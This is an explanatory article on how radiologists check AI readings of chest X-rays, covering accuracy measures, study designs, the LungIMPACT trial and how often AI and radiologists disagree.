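# Radiologists checking AI readings of chest X-rays: accuracy, disagreement and workload

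## How does a radiologist check an AI's reading of a chest X-ray?

A chest X-ray, or chest radiograph, is a flat picture of the lungs, heart, ribs and large blood vessels. A machine passes a small dose of radiation through the chest onto a detector. Bone absorbs much of the radiation and air-filled lung very little, so ribs look white and lungs dark. The test is fast and cheap, and doctors order it as a first check for pneumonia, heart failure, lung cancer and many other conditions. *Chest radiographs and machine learning* estimates that chest X-rays make up roughly 30–40% of all X-ray examinations.

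A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, normally interprets each image and writes a signed report for the doctor who requested it. In Britain, some radiographers, the staff who take the images, are also trained to write reports, but the two groups together can't keep up with demand. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK's shortfall of radiologists at 30%, with an estimated 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. Companies now sell software that also reads the images, usually on the condition that a radiologist checks its output.

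### What the image shows and what the AI adds

Radiologists call each thing they report a finding. Common findings are a nodule (a small round spot that may be an early cancer), consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus, typical of pneumonia), a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and a pneumothorax (air that has leaked between the lung and chest wall). Tubes and catheters are also findings. A patient in intensive care may have several, and the radiologist has to report where each one ends and whether it has moved since the last image. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as repetitive and tiring.

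A chest X-ray is hard to check mainly because it shows a three-dimensional chest as a flat image. Everything in the beam's path overlaps, so a rib or the heart can hide a nodule, and several diseases may appear on top of one another, as *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models* explains. Common blind spots include the tips of the lungs, the area around the lung roots, and the bones. According to older figures cited in *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, readers miss 19–22% of lung cancers on chest X-rays.

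The image also lacks much of the information a radiologist needs. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan (a three-dimensional X-ray that shows far more detail) even if the chest X-ray looks normal. For *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff at five hospital sites that had installed an AI tool. One consultant radiologist described drawing on the patient's age, ethnicity and clinical details, and said the tool could report only that "there's a blob there".

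The display varies by product. Most tools check for a fixed list of findings. The version of Lunit INSIGHT CXR that a Singapore hospital tested covers ten, and Annalise's system in Manchester covers 124. The software computes a score for each finding, often displayed as a probability, and flags the finding if the score passes a preset threshold. A heat map, a coloured patch over the image, marks the suspicious region. Newer generative models instead write a draft report in prose. Some also take in the context that the consultant missed. MAIRA-X, the model that Sharma and colleagues built at Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, uses the patient's earlier X-rays.

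### Who looks first and who signs

In the most common arrangement, the radiologist sees the AI's output while reading the image. The European Society of Thoracic Imaging's guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, calls AI used this way a concurrent reader. The software processes the image before anyone opens it, and the radiologist is the first person to look at it and signs the report. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, describe how radiologists check the output at the Singapore hospital. Each flagged finding appears as a tag with its heat map and probability. The radiologist agrees or disagrees with each tag, the software adds the accepted findings to a report template, and the radiologist types in anything the software doesn't cover, such as a catheter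 or a bone lesion. This set-up doesn't require the radiologist to study the image before the heat map, which can lead to automation bias, the habit of giving the AI's opinion more weight than it deserves.

Hospitals can keep the AI from influencing the radiologist's first reading by using it as a second reader, holding it back until the radiologist has finished. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, evaluated a version that starts only after the radiologist has signed the report. One program analyses the image, another extracts the findings from the report, and the system lists every X-ray where the image analysis found something that the report lacks. A radiologist employed by the vendor reviewed that list and sent the few cases that looked important back to the hospital, where one of its own radiologists made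 the final decision. However, the system looks only for omissions, so it would miss a finding that the radiologist reported wrongly.

Worklist prioritisation changes only the order in which the radiologist reads X-rays. In Singapore, the software sorted them into four levels: critical (for example, a suspected pneumothorax), urgent (a nodule), non-urgent (a calcification) and normal (none of the ten findings). The radiologist read all of them, most urgent first, and signed every report. Software can prioritise X-rays without showing the radiologist any markings. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, studied a triage function that runs in the background and assigns only a priority. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* describes one Singapore clinic where the family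 doctor could look at an X-ray that the AI had labelled normal and act on it straight away, before the radiologist's report, which followed by the next day.

When a generative model is used, the radiologist starts from a report drafted by the AI. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) put such a model into live use across a 12-hospital system in Chicago. The model produced a draft in about three seconds. The radiologist opened it in the usual reporting software, compared it with the image, corrected it and signed. For chest X-rays, radiologists made a median of about 31 word changes per 100 words of draft. They also have to look for invented details. In *AI and Chest X-Rays*, published by the Radiological Society of North America, the thoracic radiologist Amy Hong gives the example of a draft that refers to an earlier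 scan that never took place.

Under autonomous reporting, nobody checks the AI's reading of some patients' X-rays. The imaging company Sectra sells one such product, ChestLink, made by Oxipit. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, the software reports and signs off X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal, and no radiologist opens them. The rest go, with overlays and labels, to a radiologist, who signs them as before. UK rules currently forbid autonomous reporting because a human must sign every report.

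### Right and wrong answers in 1,000 X-rays

Researchers score a radiologist or an AI against a reference standard, which is often the judgment of an expert panel and sometimes a later CT scan or a confirmed diagnosis. A panel looks at the same flat image as the reader being scored, so it may overlook the same hidden nodule. A confirmed diagnosis is more reliable, but Bramley and colleagues cite an official English estimate that up to 20% of lung cancers are undetectable on a chest X-ray, so a reader can be marked down for missing cancers that nobody could have seen. When the standard is a single radiologist's report, a correct AI finding that the radiologist overlooked counts as an error.

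Suppose an AI examines 1,000 chest X-rays for lung cancer, and the reference standard puts cancer in ten of them. The numbers are invented.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the X-ray | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| AI does not flag it | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that the AI calls abnormal, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of normal cases that it calls normal, here 891 of 990, also 90%. Both figures depend on the threshold. If the hospital lowers it, the AI may catch the tenth cancer, but it will also flag more healthy people.

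The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the AI's scores rank X-rays with cancer above those without, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. Pairing each of the ten cancer X-rays with each of the 990 others makes 9,900 pairs. The AUC is the fraction of these pairs in which the cancer X-ray has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. If the count is 9,405, the AUC is 0.95. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

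An AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity sounds dependable, yet of its 108 flags only nine are cancers. More than nine in ten are false alarms. The reason is simply that healthy people outnumber patients by 99 to 1, so a 10% error rate among the healthy swamps a 90% success rate among the sick. In general, the share of flags that are correct equals

sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

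where prevalence is the share of X-rays with the disease. Raise the prevalence in the table from 1% to 20% and the same AI is right in 180 of 260 flags, or 69%. Keep it at 1%, and specificity would have to reach 99.1% before true and false alarms balanced. Overall accuracy is no guide here either. A program that called every X-ray normal would be correct 99% of the time and would find no cancer at all.

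The real figures from Manchester are very close to the invented ones. Bramley and colleagues tested different sets of AI findings as triggers for an urgent read. With 18 findings, the system had a sensitivity of 90.8% and a specificity of 90.0%, and 8.4% of its flags would have been cancers. With 32 findings, sensitivity rose to 95.9%, but specificity fell to 79.1% and the share of correct flags fell to 4.4%. These figures are modelled, and the researchers assumed that 1% of patients had a detectable cancer. They measured sensitivity only on cancers where the original report had already described an abnormality, so the study cannot show how well the AI detects cancers that radiologists miss. One author worked for the AI's maker and another for Sectra. Even a far more specific system can produce a sizeable share of false alarms when the condition is rare. Huang and colleagues ran an alert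 for unexpected pneumothorax on 97,651 X-rays. The alert had a specificity of 99.9%, but in 22 of its 78 flags the radiologist's final report recorded no pneumothorax.

The flags are useful even though most are false alarms. In the invented table, a flagged patient has a 1 in 12 chance of cancer, compared with 1 in 892 for an unflagged patient. But when the disease is rare, the radiologist spends most of the checking effort on rejecting flags, and has to stay alert for the occasional correct one.

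### What each kind of study can establish

Most evidence on whether AI helps radiologists comes from reader studies, in which they read a fixed set of past cases with and without the AI. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) is a typical small example. Readers read 35 chest X-rays in each of three sessions, one of them with AI. The sessions were two weeks apart so that readers' memory of the images would fade, and a panel of six radiologists supplied the reference standard. Because the images and readers stay the same, any change in accuracy is easier to attribute to the AI. The design is also inexpensive enough to test many variations, including deliberately wrong AI output. Results also depend on who the readers are, and in this study they ranged from medical students to radiologists not yet board-certified.

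Researchers fill the test set with disease because a realistic sample of 100 X-rays might include one cancer or none, but this changes how people search. In a laboratory experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Radiologists also miss more when disease is rare, although the best evidence comes from mammography (breast X-rays). For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, researchers added cases to the everyday work of a 14-radiologist practice. Even with the added cases, only about 1% of the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed a larger share of cancers there than six of them did in a test where cancer was common.

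Participants also know that they are taking a test and that their answers won't harm any patient. In another mammography experiment, *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five readers using their own judgement wanted to call back between 18.5% and 34% of the women for more tests, compared with about 10% in normal clinical practice. The researchers suggest that the readers expected more disease than usual and knew that nobody would be recalled.

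So the accuracy levels in a reader study probably do not carry over to a hospital. The difference between reading with and without AI is more likely to carry over, because both conditions share the same artificial setting, but even that is open to doubt. If the AI from the table were used on a test set where half the X-rays show cancer, 90% of its flags would be correct, and a radiologist would have good reason to trust them. In the clinic, 90% of the same software's flags are wrong, and the radiologist may come to treat them quite differently.

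Randomised trials take place in ordinary care and let chance decide which patients get the new arrangement, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck. The largest one here is LungIMPACT, which Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. They randomly assigned whole days at five English hospital trusts to AI prioritisation or the normal queue, covering 93,326 X-rays, and followed patients through to CT and diagnosis. No reader study can measure these outcomes, but measuring them requires a large trial. Only 0.6% of the X-rays showed lung cancer, so LungIMPACT needed nearly 100,000 of them to collect 558 cancers. A trial also measures only the effect of what differs between its groups. Reporters in LungIMPACT could see the AI's markings every day, so the comparison shows the effect of reordering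 the queue but not whether the markings help.

Observational studies examine what happens when a hospital starts using the software. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 reports written with AI drafts to the same number that the same radiologists had written earlier without them. The reports came from routine work with real patients, so disease occurred at its usual rate. But the radiologists could choose whether to open a draft, and the two sets of reports came from different months, so habit, case mix or a quieter season might account for part of any difference. A control group of radiologists who did not use the drafts helps rule out some of these explanations, but the radiologists who chose to use them may still have differed from those who did not.

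Hospitals can also run the AI on live X-rays and hide its output from everyone, as Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) did at five NHS sites in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*. Such a silent trial tests the software on unselected patients without putting them at risk, and because the radiologists never see the output, their reports remain an independent opinion. Reports are no longer independent once the output is visible, and Woznitza and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which findings their reporters would have made without the AI. The same uncertainty applies to any count of disagreements from a hospital where the AI's output is already visible.

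## How often do radiologists and AI disagree, and who is right?

The largest count of disagreements between radiologists and AI comes from LungIMPACT, the English trial that randomised whole days to AI prioritisation or the normal queue. Between July 2023 and December 2024, the Indian company Qure.ai's program qXR analysed chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five NHS trusts. Woznitza and colleagues compared its findings with the signed reports for 93,326 X-rays and found that they differed on 30.3%. Interpreting that figure requires knowing what the trial changed and what the people writing the reports could see.

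### Faster reports, but no faster diagnosis

Prioritisation days covered 45,987 X-rays and the other days 47,339. An earlier trial by members of the same team, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, gave good reason to expect a benefit. In that trial, radiographers reported X-rays on the spot and could send patients for a CT the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, although the trial included only 49 cancers.

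In LungIMPACT the reports did arrive sooner, but nothing after them did.

| Median time to | Normal queue | AI prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time is statistically significant. The wait for a CT looks longer than the wait for a diagnosis because many patients had a CT months later for unrelated reasons. Among CTs within 14 days of the X-ray, the median wait was 8 days in both groups. Cancers were also at similar stages when doctors found them. For time to diagnosis, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 17% reduction to a 16% increase, which is compatible with a small effect but not with anything like the halving in the earlier trial. In 2024,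 AuntMinnieEurope's *Chest x-ray AI triage can improve lung cancer CT routing* reported an interim benefit for CT that disappeared in the final analysis.

Thirteen hours is a small part of a 46-day wait. The NHS standard is a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray. The five trusts met it only 477 times in the whole trial, 241 times with prioritisation and 236 without. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," the principal investigator, Nick Woznitza, said in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial.

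The trial's registry entry, *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (ISRCTN, 2023), confirms that reporters had the AI's output in both groups and that only its timing differed. The archive held the original image and a copy with the AI's markings, but it is unclear how carefully busy reporters looked at the marked copy.

The 30.3% disagreement rate was measured after the reporters had had a chance to accept the AI's opinion. A reporter who saw a correct flag and added the finding to the report turned a disagreement into an agreement, so two independent readings would probably differ more often. A reporter who accepted a wrong flag also removed a disagreement, and because the reviewers looked only at disagreements, they would never have seen that error.

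### What reviewers found in the 28,261 disagreements

qXR looks for 29 findings, and an X-ray counted as a disagreement if the AI and the report differed on any of them. That happened on 28,261 X-rays. Experienced chest radiologists or reporting radiographers at each hospital re-examined 26,505 of these and recorded what the patient needed next. They skipped the other 1,756, where the only dispute was over a common and less serious finding, such as an enlarged heart, and the reviewers had already reached a preset limit for that finding.

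| Reviewers' recommendation | X-rays | Lung cancers diagnosed later |
|---|---|---|
| No actionable finding | 21,511 | 57 |
| Suspected lung cancer, refer for CT | 672 | 232 |
| Nodule that needs a CT | 559 | 52 |
| Suspected other cancer | 52 | 5 |
| Other chest finding for a lung specialist | 488 | 11 |
| Finding outside the chest that needs hospital care | 146 | 0 |
| Incidental finding for the family doctor | 3,077 | 21 |

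Woznitza and colleagues report 6,750 actionable cases in their abstract, or 23.9% of all disagreements, but the six actionable rows of the table add up to only 4,994. The difference, 1,756, equals the number of X-rays that nobody reviewed. Subtracting the 21,511 non-actionable cases from all 28,261 disagreements gives the abstract's figure, but this counts every unreviewed X-ray as actionable. Subtracting them from the 26,505 reviewed cases gives 4,994, or 18.8% of those reviewed. If none of the unreviewed X-rays was actionable, the share of all disagreements would be 17.7%. The true share is probably closer to that than to 23.9%, because reviewers skipped X-rays only in the less serious categories.

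The 18.8% figure does not measure how often the AI was right and the reporter wrong. Three in five of the actionable cases were incidental findings for the family doctor. More importantly, the reviewers recorded what the patient needed, which the original report may already have recommended. The cancer counts suggest that this was common. The reviewed X-rays led to 378 lung cancer diagnoses, but the AI and the report disagreed on whether the X-ray was abnormal for only 75 cancer patients in the whole trial. Most of the 378 must therefore have had an X-ray that both called abnormal, and the disagreement was over some other finding or the label. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few definite errors by reporters and have not finished counting them.

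They do give the AI's results for each type of finding, with the expert review as the reference standard.

| Finding | AI flags confirmed | AI flags rejected | Share confirmed | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity (any abnormal white area in the lung) | 7,931 | 11,284 | 41% | 0.40 |
| Nodule | 1,306 | 5,783 | 18% | 0.78 |
| Pleural effusion | 1,935 | 2,827 | 41% | 0.89 |
| Enlarged lung root | 186 | 2,997 | 6% | 0.89 |
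| Enlarged heart | 1,425 | 2,141 | 40% | 0.92 |
| Widened central chest | 73 | 667 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Pneumothorax | 11 | 447 | 2% | 0.98 |
| Cavity | 40 | 257 | 13% | 0.99 |
| Other | 1,068 | 1,730 | 38% | 0.93 |

A specificity of 0.40 for opacity would mean that the AI wrongly flags 60% of the people who have none. But these figures cover only the 28,261 X-rays with a disagreement somewhere. The other 65,065 are missing, and on many of them the AI and the reporter will have agreed, presumably correctly, that there was no opacity. Within the disagreements, the AI correctly left 7,651 X-rays unflagged out of 18,935 without an opacity. If *N* of the agreed X-rays also had no opacity, specificity across the whole trial would be

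(7,651 + *N*) ÷ (18,935 + *N*).

*N* can't exceed 65,065, so the real value is at most 0.87. It is at least 0.40, and probably well above that. The shares of confirmed flags are also lower than they would be in daily practice, because the table leaves out correct flags on X-rays where the AI and the report agreed on everything.

The number of rejected flags is more reliable, since nearly every false alarm a reporter rejected produced a disagreement. The AI raised 11,284 opacity flags that were false according to the reference standard, about one for every eight X-rays in the trial. Reporters told the researchers they could dismiss most false alarms quickly.

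Of the 5,783 rejected nodule flags, 150 (2.6%) belonged to patients who were later diagnosed with lung cancer, compared with a rate of 0.6% across the trial. The AI had not necessarily found those cancers, since the tumour may have been elsewhere in the lung, or the AI may have labelled as a nodule what the reviewer called an opacity. The reviewers' overall judgement was much more reliable. Of the patients they wanted to refer for suspected lung cancer, 35% turned out to have it, compared with 0.3% of those with no actionable finding.

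### Who called the 558 cancers abnormal

For 558 patients, the two readings can be set against a later diagnosis of lung cancer.

| X-ray called abnormal by | Patients with lung cancer | Median days to CT | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 450 | 8 | 38 |
| Reporter only | 22 | 15 | 50 |
| AI only | 53 | 46 | 106 |
| Neither | 33 | 72 | 177 |

The AI called 503 of the 558 X-rays abnormal (90%), and the reporters called 472 abnormal (85%). Both figures count X-rays called abnormal for any reason, so if a program flags an enlarged heart but misses a tumour, the X-ray still counts as a detected cancer. A program that flags more X-rays will have more of these accidental successes, so the AI's higher figure may not mean it was better at finding cancer. The reporters could see the AI's markings, so their 85% partly reflects the AI's readings.

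The 53 patients whom only the AI flagged are the most troubling group, because their time to diagnosis was 2.27 times as long as when both the AI and the reporter called the X-ray abnormal (95% confidence interval 1.75 to 2.96). For the 22 whom only the reporter flagged, the ratio was 1.24, which could easily be due to chance. This fits with how the hospitals work, since a report of a suspicious finding leads to a CT referral and an AI flag has no effect unless the reporter takes it up.

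The delay may not be entirely due to reporters dismissing correct flags. Cancers that a reporter overlooks are likely to be fainter than those everyone sees, and the AI's mark may not have been on the tumour. The researchers also added this analysis after the trial. Still, in each of these cases a reporter had access to the marked image and signed a report without an abnormality. According to UCLH, the researchers think some of these patients could have been diagnosed at an earlier stage, and want to find out whether the cases have a pattern. The 53 cases amount to about one for every 1,760 X-rays. Deciding whether reporters' rejected flags should all be followed up would require comparing those 53 with the number of patients without cancer who would also be called back.

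### Why other studies find anything from 13% to 43%

Studies in other settings give very different rates. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) covers routine health checks at three Korean centres, where radiologists saw the AI's output before they finished their reports. *Navigating the Spectrum* (Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) covers X-rays from the university hospital in Greifswald, Germany. The original reporters worked without AI, and two chest radiologists, who could see the AI's answer, then re-examined every disagreement. The table gives the rate after their corrections. Topff and colleagues used AI double reading, which checks reports after the radiologist has signed them, at a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands.

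| Study | Patients | X-rays or patients | Findings that could count | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Health checks, mean age 49 | 3,113 | 3 | 13.2% |
| Topff and colleagues | General hospital and cancer centre | 25,104 | 7, omissions only | 21.1% |
| Woznitza and colleagues | Referred by family doctors | 93,326 | 29 | 30.3% |
| Kromrey and colleagues | Emergency and hospital patients, median age 66 | 1,506 | 4 | 42.9% |

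Disagreement rates vary partly because of the patients, since radiologists and AI disagree less often about healthy chests. In the Korean data, they disagreed on 12% of the X-rays that the radiologist called normal and 26% of those with a significant abnormality. The Dutch hospitals used the same software, which raised alerts on 20.1% of X-rays at the general hospital and 24.6% at the cancer centre, where about half of the reports described something abnormal.

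The definition of a disagreement probably matters even more, because small differences per finding can add up to a high rate of disagreement per patient. In Greifswald, the AI and the radiologists agreed on 86.7% of individual judgements. But each patient had four judgements (fracture, pneumonia, nodule and effusion), and a difference on any one of them counted the patient as a disagreement. If the four were independent, the chance of at least one difference would be 1 − 0.867⁴, or 43.5%, close to the 42.9% that Kromrey and colleagues observed. With 29 findings, as in LungIMPACT, differences on 1.2% of judgements would produce a disagreement on 30% of X-rays. Findings aren't really independent, so these calculations are only a rough guide.

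Kim and colleagues, by contrast, used a lenient definition. They counted a case as an agreement even if the radiologist accepted only some of the AI's findings, or accepted them all and added another. Counting those 47 cases as disagreements would raise the disagreement rate from 13.2% to 14.7%. CT studies show that a strict definition can produce a much higher rate. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the AI and the report had to match on the presence, number, size and location of nodules, and they did not match in 84% of 650 examinations. The radiologist who reviewed the mismatches sided with the original report in all but two. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), where the only question was whether a CT showed blood clots in the lung, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positives and 97% of its negatives.

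The disagreement rate also depends on the threshold and the product. The Korean centres flagged any lesion with a score of 15% or more, a cut-off chosen to catch 95% of abnormalities. At that setting the AI flagged 20% of a mostly healthy population, and radiologists called more than half of the flagged X-rays normal. A higher threshold would have produced fewer disagreements. Differences between products can be much larger. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported on a comparison of seven AI tools for detecting lung cancer on chest X-rays, in which sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8% and specificity from 58.9% to 98.4%. Compared with radiologists' reports, one tool added 10 false positives and another more than 2,000. One hospital's disagreement rate is therefore a poor predictor of the rate at another hospital with different software.

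In most of these disagreements, including 343 of the 412 in the Korean study and about 620 of the 803 in Greifswald, the AI flagged something that the radiologist considered normal. The gap in false alarms can be even wider in health screening. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* found 0.002 false positives per examination for human first readers and 0.065 to 0.147 for three AI products, although all three products also detected more of the suspected cancers.

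The Greifswald study gives the most detail on what causes the software's false alarms. It mistook nipple shadows, catheters and crossing ribs for nodules, and the edges of the shoulder joint for fractures. In young women it sometimes read dense breast tissue as pneumonia. Pleural effusion was the exception to the general pattern, because the radiologists reported 143 cases that the AI had missed. A small effusion shows best in a side view, which the radiologists had and the software did not use. The AI also found some rib fractures and small nodules that the original reporters had overlooked. None of these judgments was based on a CT or a confirmed diagnosis. In Greifswald, two radiologists who already knew what the AI had found decided which reading was correct.

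### One real miss in 151 alerts

The Dutch double-reading study comes closest to measuring how often AI catches something a radiologist missed, because the software couldn't have influenced the reports. The software raised 5,289 alerts. The vendor's radiologist judged 47 of them clinically relevant, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35. That is one confirmed miss for every 151 alerts, or for every 717 X-rays.

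Many of the other alerts were AI errors or unimportant findings, and some came from the wording of the report. In a random sample of the reports behind the alerts, 18% used loose phrases such as "known extensive disease", which the text-reading program could not match to a specific finding. In those cases the radiologist may well have seen the same finding that the AI flagged.

The 35 misses were 25 nodules, six small pneumothoraces and four consolidations. About half of the nodules measured at least a centimetre. One, on an X-ray reported as normal, turned out to be a metastasis of ovarian cancer. At the general hospital, the recovered nodules added 2.6% to the number that radiologists had found. When the hospital radiologists rejected an alert that the vendor's radiologist had kept, they usually did so because they weren't convinced that the finding was there.

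The count of 35 real misses is best treated as a minimum. A single radiologist with five years' experience reviewed all the alerts, spending an average of about three seconds on each, without the patients' earlier images. The hospitals saw only the 47 alerts this radiologist selected, so the count leaves out any real miss the radiologist dismissed. Even so, the number would have to be many times larger to change the overall conclusion. In a comment for the European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*, Topff names the volume of alerts that need human review as a challenge for the system.

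The confirmed misses were 0.7% of the alerts, whereas 18.8% of the reviewed disagreements in LungIMPACT were actionable. The figures differ partly because the studies counted different things. Topff and colleagues counted only findings that the report omitted and that could have harmed the patient. LungIMPACT's reviewers counted any X-ray that needed further action, including those showing only minor matters for the family doctor and, it seems, many showing problems that the reporter had already described.

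### How often radiologists disagree with each other

Radiologists also disagree with each other, and how often they do depends just as much on how researchers count. Topff and colleagues cite studies that found differences of 1–3% in a mix of cases similar to daily practice. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, readers who only had to label X-rays as normal or abnormal differed on about 5%. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) examined 500 X-rays that five radiologists had each labelled independently. All five agreed that atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, was present in 32 X-rays and absent in 200. They disagreed on the other 268, more than half of the total.

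*CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent source, collected readings from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. On a test set of 300 X-rays, human readers disagreed with each other 31.8% of the time on whether a given finding was present. Three AI models (GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5) disagreed with human readers 32.3% of the time. These similar rates may not be enough to show that AI differs from radiologists no more than radiologists differ from each other.

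There are several reasons for caution. The AI comparison used 604 different images, and the AI models were general or open ones rather than the commercial X-ray tools that hospitals buy. More than half of the human readers were still in training. The readers could also open the original report after about two minutes, which would tend to make their answers more alike.

The 31.8% is also hard to reconcile with other results from the same project. Across 22,712 X-rays with more than one reader, Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, a score where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa for pneumothorax was 0.92. On a yes-or-no question, two readers would disagree by chance at most half the time, so a kappa of 0.92 means that they differ on no more than 4% of X-rays. Yet the disagreement rate for pneumothorax in the 300-image test set was 37.6%. The two figures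 can't be measures of the same thing. Perhaps the higher one leaves out the many X-rays on which everyone agreed that the finding was absent. Either way, the 31.8% isn't comparable with LungIMPACT's 30.3%, which is the share of X-rays with a difference on at least one of 29 findings.

Comparisons of individual findings are more informative. Human readers in *CheXthought* agreed very well on pleural effusion (kappa 0.90) but poorly on lung opacity (0.44) and pneumonia (0.30). Opacity was also the main source of disagreement in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), where radiologists judged lists of findings suggested by a language model. So some opacity flags in LungIMPACT were probably rejected because the category is vague and two radiologists would also have disagreed about them.

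The AI models disagreed with human readers about effusion more than the readers disagreed with each other, but less about pneumonia. In Greifswald, kappa between the AI and the radiologists was 0.63 for effusion, against 0.90 among human readers, and 0.46 for pneumonia, somewhat above the human figure. In *CheXthought*, the disagreement rate for effusion was 42.5% between AI and humans and 29.8% among humans, while for pneumonia the rates were 20.0% and 32.6%. The patients and software differed, so the exact gaps mean little. But when an AI and a radiologist disagree about an effusion, one of them has probably made a mistake that a side view could expose, whereas a second radiologist might not settle a disagreement about pneumonia.

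## Does seeing the AI's reading make radiologists more accurate?

Showing a radiologist the AI's reading can improve a report only if the AI is right about something the radiologist would have got wrong and the radiologist accepts the correction. The first condition depends on how accurate the AI is by itself, and the second on how well radiologists can tell its correct flags from its false alarms. Because of the second condition, even a very accurate AI may help less than expected.

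### AI alone against radiologists

Some early comparisons favoured the AI. In 2019 an algorithm classified chest X-rays and located lesions more accurately than 15 physicians, some of them thoracic radiologists (Ridley, *AI outperforms physicians for interpreting chest x-rays*). Louis Plesner, a radiologist in Copenhagen, has objected that in many such studies the doctors saw only the image, without the patient's history or earlier X-rays.

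Plesner's team compared four commercial tools with the reports that 72 radiologists wrote in ordinary practice. *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, summarises the results for 2,040 consecutive X-rays from four Danish hospitals. About a third showed a pneumothorax, a pleural effusion or airspace disease (fluid or pus in the lung, as in pneumonia). The tools detected between 62% and 95% of abnormalities, depending on the tool and the finding, which was similar to the radiologists. However, the tools' flags were wrong more often than the radiologists' were. When radiologists reported a pneumothorax, they were right 96% of the time, compared with 56% to 86% for the tools, and at least half of the tools' flags for airspace disease were wrong.

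The Danish patients had a median age of 72 and often had several abnormalities at once. The tools had their lowest specificity on X-rays with four or more findings. All four wrongly labelled a fold of skin as a pneumothorax in one patient and scarring as airspace disease in another. They also often missed faint abnormalities. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Raises Doubt About AI Sensitivity for Smaller and Multiple Findings* gives a sensitivity of 33% to 61% for vague airspace disease.

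In the 2026 British study *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection*, Maiter and colleagues compared seven lung cancer tools with radiologists' own reports on 5,235 X-rays requested by family doctors in Sheffield. They used confirmed diagnoses as the reference standard and counted cancers that were visible on the image in retrospect. The radiologists' reports had a sensitivity of 59.7% and a specificity of 98.6%, while the tools' sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. These percentages fit a total of 72 visible cancers, of which the radiologists reported 43, the most sensitive tool found 56 and the least sensitive found 15. Three tools found more cancers than the radiologists and four found fewer, but all seven raised more false alarms. The figures also imply that about 37% of the tumours radiologists reported were confirmed cancers. For the tools, the share was between 1.5% and 28.4%.

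Seven thoracic specialists had written 91% of the Sheffield reports, so the software was being compared with expert readers. However, the 59.7% seems to count only reports that described a tumour. A radiologist who noted an unexplained shadow and asked for a CT may have helped the patient just as much. The tools also agreed poorly with each other, with a kappa of 0.24 according to AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection*, so a good result for one is weak evidence about the others.

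The software has done better in tests that focus on nodules. Diagnostic Imaging's *Four Out of Seven AI Algorithms Offer Better Lung Nodule Detection* describes a 2024 comparison of seven tools with 17 readers, in which four tools beat the average reader. Those four had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93, against 0.81 for the readers, according to HospiMedica's *AI Outperforms Human Readers in Detecting Lung Nodules on X-Rays*. However, 144 of the 386 patients had a nodule, and the AUC doesn't address how to choose a threshold that avoids overwhelming the radiologist with false alarms.

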